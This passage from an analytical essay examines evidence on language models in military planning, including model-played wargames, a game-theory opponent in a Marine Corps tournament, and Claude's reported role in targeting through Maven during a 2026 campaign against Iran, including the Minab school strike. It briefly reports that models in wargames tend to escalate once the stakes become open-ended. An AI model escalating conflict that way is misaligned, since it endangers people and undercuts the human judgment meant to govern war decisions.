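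The main attraction of using models is that wargames take fewer people and less time. A human wargame needs experts, umpires and several free days, so organisers can rarely repeat one often enough to separate the effect of a plan from the effect of the players. League and Dawson point out that most wargames described as analytic have too few runs and too few controls to support statistical conclusions. Human players are also influenced by their moods and backgrounds, and tend to act more readily than real governments do. With models, a researcher can change one thing, such as the position of the reserve, keep everything else the same and play again.

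If the model that wrote a plan also plays the enemy, it may fail to exploit a weakness that it overlooked when planning. The Air Force could reduce this risk by using a different model for each side.

Niewood also suggested building "personas of commanders and operators" to bring some of the confusion of war into the games. He warned that adversaries may think differently from Americans, and Losey reports a retired general's point that China has not recently fought a major regional war that others could observe. Because there is so little evidence about Chinese commanders, a simulated one is attractive but almost impossible to check. Tests of personas so far suggest that a model can easily sound like an aggressive general and still make its usual choices.

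Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, has long warned about escalation. According to the episode notes for Schneider and McSpadden (2026), *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen*, she explains why models tend to escalate once the stakes become open-ended. She co-authored the experiments by Rivera and colleagues and by Lamparth and colleagues, so her warning is not independent of their evidence. It also fits poorly with GPT-5.2's results, since that model was most restrained in the games without a deadline.

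Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, makes a broader case against models as players. She discusses matrix games, in which players propose actions and argue about what would happen, instead of looking up results in a table. Such games exist to study how people decide. Cohen argues that a model has no grudges, doesn't forget as people do, knows more than any one official and treats victory as a target to optimise. In her view, removing the human players defeats the game's purpose. She doubts that language models will ever play as experts do.

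Her argument is strong for games about human behaviour. A team that wants to know how tired officials handle a crisis cannot learn it from a machine that doesn't get tired. Her argument is weaker for games that test a plan, because the opponent mainly has to find the plan's faults and can do that without holding grudges. Designers can also imitate some human limits. Payne's game gave the models a memory that faded, except for major betrayals, but his experiment did not test whether this made them forget in the way that leaders do.

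Without a model, the staff's own intelligence officer usually plays the enemy. That officer is not a real enemy commander either, and has often helped write the plan's assumptions. A model that imitates a Chinese general poorly may therefore still be useful alongside an American intelligence officer. Staffs could test this by planting several weaknesses in each of a set of plans, having intelligence officers and models attack the same plans, and comparing what they find. This would show which is better at exposing faults, but not which behaves more like the enemy.

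The assumption that a chatbot's plan allows for an enemy who adapts is therefore still largely untested. The experiments with model players mostly measured how the models behave in crises between states, and none tested whether a chatbot's campaign plan survives an enemy who studies it and changes his approach. A model opponent could help to reject bad plans, but before using one to show that a plan is good, researchers would have to show that success against the model predicts success against skilled people.

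### The Mindgame tournament

In October 2026, Marine Corps University announced a contest between people and a different kind of AI. Active and reserve members of the US armed forces, government civilians and defence contractors could apply until 14 November (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*). Players compete online in the military simulation Command Professional Edition, in scenarios with drone swarms and aircraft carriers. The tournament was due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, and no results had come out in its first few days.

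The opponent comes from the company Strategy Robot and, according to the announcement, uses "computational game-theory techniques". A program of this kind typically looks for a strategy that does well even against an opponent who knows it and responds as well as possible, whereas a chatbot proposes moves that resemble what people have written about similar situations.

At the river, for example, the enemy can attack the bridge or the ford, and the brigade can station its reserve at either. Suppose the enemy's chances of success are:

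| | Reserve at the bridge | Reserve at the ford |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy attacks the bridge | 30% | 60% |
| Enemy attacks the ford | 80% | 20% |

If the enemy always attacks the ford, the brigade will learn to wait there, and the attack will succeed only 20 percent of the time. If the enemy chooses at random, attacking the ford one time in three and the bridge otherwise, it succeeds about 47 percent of the time wherever the brigade puts its reserve, so the brigade gains nothing by trying to predict the attack. Real games have far too many moves to fit in such a small table, so programs have to search and approximate.

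Such an opponent is good at finding weaknesses in a plan, but it may not resemble a real enemy, who has habits, makes mistakes and obeys orders. It also has no information about the world outside the simulation, so if the software exaggerates what a drone swarm can do to a carrier, a strong player will exploit the exaggeration.

Programs built for particular games, such as chess, Go and poker, have been beating people for years. These victories are poor evidence of what chatbots can do. Meta's researchers built a program that played Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, at a human level. It combined a language model with other methods, but Rivera and colleagues point out that the core planning came from a separate algorithm trained for the game. Weller and colleagues expect programs trained by repeated play to make better opponents than language models in games with fixed moves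 and scores.

If the Mindgame program defeats most of its human opponents, that will be evidence about Strategy Robot's software rather than about chatbots, because the tournament's only language model is in a review tool. Players can ask this tool about their strengths and weaknesses after a game. Harper reports that participants in general will have access to it, so the results are unlikely to show whether it makes anyone a better commander. To test that, the organisers would have to withhold the tool from a random half of the players.

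## What use in real operations shows

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air and missile campaign against Iran. American headquarters used Claude in the US part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury. Unlike tests and games, the campaign shows a language model being used in a war against a real enemy. People arguing about the campaign repeatedly cite two figures, the 1,000 targets that American forces hit in the first 24 hours and the 13,000 they hit in 38 days. Writers have changed the meaning of both figures when repeating them.

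### What Claude did inside Maven

Claude reached the headquarters through the Maven Smart System, which the contractor Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar, signals and documents on a single map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box. An officer can select a target, compare the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike from the same screen. Officers use language models through a separate Palantir product, where they can ask questions about documents in plain language and build simple assistants. Claude filled this role because Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks.

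Image recognition or an ordinary ranking program may therefore have done some of what headlines credit to Claude. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* cites a source familiar with Claude's military use, who said that it mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports and that people still ran the targeting. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) lists a wider range of uses for AI tools in general, including helping to prioritise targets and building strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons that carry out an attack.

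All of this is intelligence work and targeting. Designing the campaign would have meant deciding what the strikes should achieve, what order to carry them out in, what to do if Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, and how to end the war. At the bridge, software like Maven could find enemy vehicles near the ford and match guns to them, but the brigade would still have to decide which bank to defend.

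The term "course of action" obscures this difference because it has two meanings. A staff's courses of action are rival plans for the whole mission. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, seems to have meant the choice of a weapon for one target when he said in March that Maven could go from identifying a target to coming up with a course of action to acting on it. A Pentagon spokesperson said that Maven can draft "potential future courses of action" from intelligence reports, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. That may be closer to staff planning, but the Pentagon declined to give examples from Iran.

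In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Palantir expected language models to suggest strategies in the future, but that they could not yet do so. None of these accounts shows a model designing the campaign. Given the secrecy, though, an officer may well have asked Claude for a campaign plan without the public hearing of it.

### Where the two figures come from

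The figure of 1,000 comes from a Washington Post report of 4 March. According to its opening, which The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprinted, the US military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven. A later passage, quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), describes the planning before the attack, when Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

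Later writers merged the two statements. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites the Post for the claim that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also says Claude suggested about 1,000 on the first day. The Post's account supports 1,000 targets struck and hundreds suggested by Claude, but it is unknown how many of the suggested targets were among those struck. Many of the other struck targets probably came from the list that, according to Albergotti, American analysts had compiled over decades.

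The figure of 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days goes back at least to a White House accounting of 8 April, cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Stanley repeated it in May and said that the operation had "leveraged" Maven. Some articles instead report 13,000 strikes, which is a different count because one target may take several weapons. Nobody has published how many of the 13,000 targets came from Maven's suggestions, let alone Claude's.

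IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* also reports a Pentagon claim that a different chatbot, Grok, helped deliver those strikes in 96 hours. It is hard to see how this could describe the opening of the war, because CBS News reported in March that Claude was then the only large language model operating on the Pentagon's classified systems.

### Why target counts do not measure planning

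Hitting many targets is useful only if it serves the purpose of the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes him as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

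The daily counts also depended on more than software. American forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day. A video of a briefing on 11 March by Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, gave a total of 5,500, or about 410 a day after the first day. Over the remaining 26 days the average was about 290. The pace probably fell because the military had prepared targets and missiles for the opening attack and later targets were harder to find or hit, not because Maven got slower. Retired Rear Adm. Mark Montgomery told CBS News that traditional arms makers supplied 98 percent of the weapons in the war, and that the military could fight without AI, though that would be less desirable.

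No matching campaign was fought without Maven, so writers compare Epic Fury with earlier operations. Kane and Chaudhry put its tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. If 1,000 targets a day was two or three times the 2003 pace, forces in 2003 managed 300 to 500 a day without the software, so the tenfold gain must refer to something else. The 2003 campaign also supported a ground invasion and used different weapons.

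The best-documented gain comes from exercises. In the Scarlet Dragon series of 2023–24, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 war. That is a very large reduction in staff, even if the two groups' duties differed slightly. But Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, so most or all of the reduction must have come from other parts of Maven. An anonymous official quoted in a book on Maven credits language models with a further fivefold increase in targeting speed. CSIS repeats that figure without explaining how the official measured it.

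Breaking Defense also reports that Maven's users consumed about 20 billion tokens on one day of the campaign. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users. If that is right, they averaged 250,000 tokens each, about as many as a heavy civilian user consumes when writing code with AI. The military was evidently relying on the software a great deal, but token use doesn't measure the quality of the answers, and repeating a question after a wrong answer adds to the total.

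Faster targeting can make a campaign plan worse by using up weapons too soon. Suppose a force has 20,000 suitable weapons and uses 1.5 per target. At 340 targets a day, the Iran average, the weapons last 39 days, and at 1,000 a day they last 13. Somebody has to decide which pace suits the aim of the war. In September, Stanley said the war had shown that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Whether munitions will last is a basic feasibility question for a campaign, and planners apparently could not answer it well enough with Maven.

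The course of the war doesn't show whether the planning was good either. In late November, nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and few tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz. O'Connor's headline blames AI, but the former officials he cites think the systems mostly did what their makers programmed them to do. The stalemate also depended on the aims political leaders chose and on how Iran resisted, so it is about as poor a test of the software as the count from the first day.

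### The school at Minab

On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. Airwars (2026), an organisation that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. By 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. According to The New York Times (2026), officers at Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been part of the base.

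Later reports explain why nobody corrected the record. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation cited by The Decoder. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the platform officers used to develop targets also displayed warnings that intelligence was out of date. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

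Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. Albergotti's sources blamed people and thought AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because software can compare old and new satellite images or find a school in business listings. In October, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended attacking the site on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg's sources had taken part in the internal review. The sources also said that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site.

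These accounts are compatible. People left a wrong record uncorrected, and the software passed it on. A ranked list may have made things worse by making an old record look like a fresh recommendation, an instance of automation bias. As with the ford wrongly entered as impassable, every later check worked from the same wrong fact. Albergotti is right that software could have caught the error, but only if someone had set it to check for one. His sources did not know whether anyone had asked for an image comparison at Minab. It is also unclear whether a language model contributed to the recommendation. CBS News could not establish whether the military used Claude in the strike.

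The official investigation should answer some of this, but by late October the Pentagon had neither published it nor announced a release date. CNN's Zachary Cohen reported in July, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the investigator had submitted a version in April and that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the interview findings. The Defense Intelligence Agency had not begun the detailed assessment that normally follows a notable strike. One US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that assessment.

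Cohen's sources gave another reason: senior leaders did not want to repeat the previous year's embarrassment. In 2025 the agency's assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had "obliterated" the country's capabilities. Its director later lost his job. If that account is right, the analysts best placed to report that a plan had failed have reason to be cautious. Officials also announce successes at press briefings, while failures tend to reach the public through leaks, so the public record probably makes the planning look better than it was.

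### What commanders have said

Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee on 12 May that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft". Seck (2026) explains in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* that the tool converts top secret intelligence about threats to a lower classification and sends it to aircraft and drone crews. It does this in two or three seconds, compared with the 20 to 30 minutes people needed, but it does not plan anything.

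Conley's claim is plausible, because a drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 100 to 150 kilometres in the time the old method took, easily enough to come within range of a missile battery that analysts already know about. But "saved" means that aircraft would have been lost without the tool, which nobody can observe directly. Conley said his command had data indicating that they would have been, but outsiders who have not seen the data cannot tell whether they cover only aircraft that turned away from a launcher about to fire or every aircraft that was warned. He was also praising his own command's work before a committee of Congress.

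Cooper's statement in March was more general. He said that AI tools help leaders sift data and reduce work that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always decide what to shoot. DefenseScoop noted that he did not identify the systems. Commanders can judge well how much time a tool saves, because they see how long a task takes before and after it arrives. They are less able to judge whether the resulting plan is better than the one their staff would have written without the tool, because they never see that plan.

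### How the Pentagon tests what it adopts

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt the most capable new models within 30 days of release. It also set up a board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not written into law. In June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also made assurance, the work of ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it named no office to do this work and directed no money to it.

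The strategy's priority projects were due to give their first demonstrations in July. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed the deadline and said nothing about the projects' status. Large programmes often run late, so the delay does not show that the projects are failing. But Congress and the public still lack the evidence from near-operational settings that the demonstrations should have produced. Meanwhile, the number of AI companies cleared for the most classified networks rose from one to eight in May, with no matching growth in staff or facilities for evaluation.

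Other published measures mostly track how much people use the tools. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that the Pentagon announced a 1,775 percent increase in AI use, though under half of its employees use AI and the quality of the work remains uncertain.

There is a serious case for moving fast. Stanley said that a new system may take 18 months to get from its first announcement to permission to run on Pentagon networks, and by then newer models will have overtaken it. That delay matters because newer models can do noticeably better, as in MA-Bench. Stanley argues that the way the department has always worked is "the most risky course of action". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends putting such tools into command centres during real operations, partly because engineers learn from how officers use them. Kane and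 Chaudhry also think removing the old barriers was overdue, but they object that operators will not trust a model if nobody has mapped how it fails, and will end up bypassing it.

They support this with a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those figures are a poor guide to how often a model will make errors when summarising reports it has been given. But they show that error rates vary a great deal between tasks, so approval for one task should not count as approval for all.

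A 30-day limit is easier to defend for a tool that summarises reports than for one that recommends how to fight. A month is long enough to run an automatically graded test such as MA-Bench, and perhaps to have a few officers check summaries for errors. It is too short for several human staffs to plan the same campaign for comparison, or for a major exercise with a live opponent. Many campaign-level uses are still proposals. CSET suggests that such tools could help with ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle for planning air sorties, and finds that the main obstacle is data kept in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

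### Other armed forces

Evidence from outside the United States mostly concerns simulations or single components. Air Force Times quotes a Ukrainian named Matviyuk, who says automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. It also cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Both findings concern image recognition, and the Pentagon data are at least two years old. They provide little evidence about Claude, except that a language model summarising such detections would start from many wrong ones.

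The experiment by CAE and Britain's Dstl and the Chinese IFPV study both used simulations. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London think tank RUSI, warns that as these tools become routine, armed forces may give up human consideration for speed. It makes an argument about American and Israeli practice and is not an evaluation by British forces. If any of these countries claimed that chatbots improve its campaign planning, it would need the same evidence as the United States would for such a claim.

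### From a test score to a war

Good test results predict good results in war only if models that score well on graded tests also produce plans that do well in exercises, and those plans also do well against a real enemy. The connection weakens at each step. Suppose test grades correlate at 0.5 with exercise results, and exercise results correlate at 0.5 with results in war. If the grades predict war only through the exercises, their correlation with results in war is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and they account for about 6 percent of the variation in those results. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation that weak at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about 120 campaigns with plans graded in advance.

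No country fights that many campaigns, but an air force flies thousands of strike missions, which leave records to compare, as Blackett's convoys did. Analysts with access could check whether the targets Maven ranked highly turned out to be what the records described, and how often the fuel and timings in a strike package proved correct in flight. The Pentagon may already have done this in secret.

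In late winter, after Anthropic refused in a dispute with the Pentagon to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude within six months. If Maven's users switched to another model while doing the same work, their error rates before and after would also help separate the model's contribution from that of the rest of the software. The comparison would be rough, because the war changed over the same months, and it would cover only summaries, rankings and strike packages. Analysts would still have only one result for the design of the campaign.
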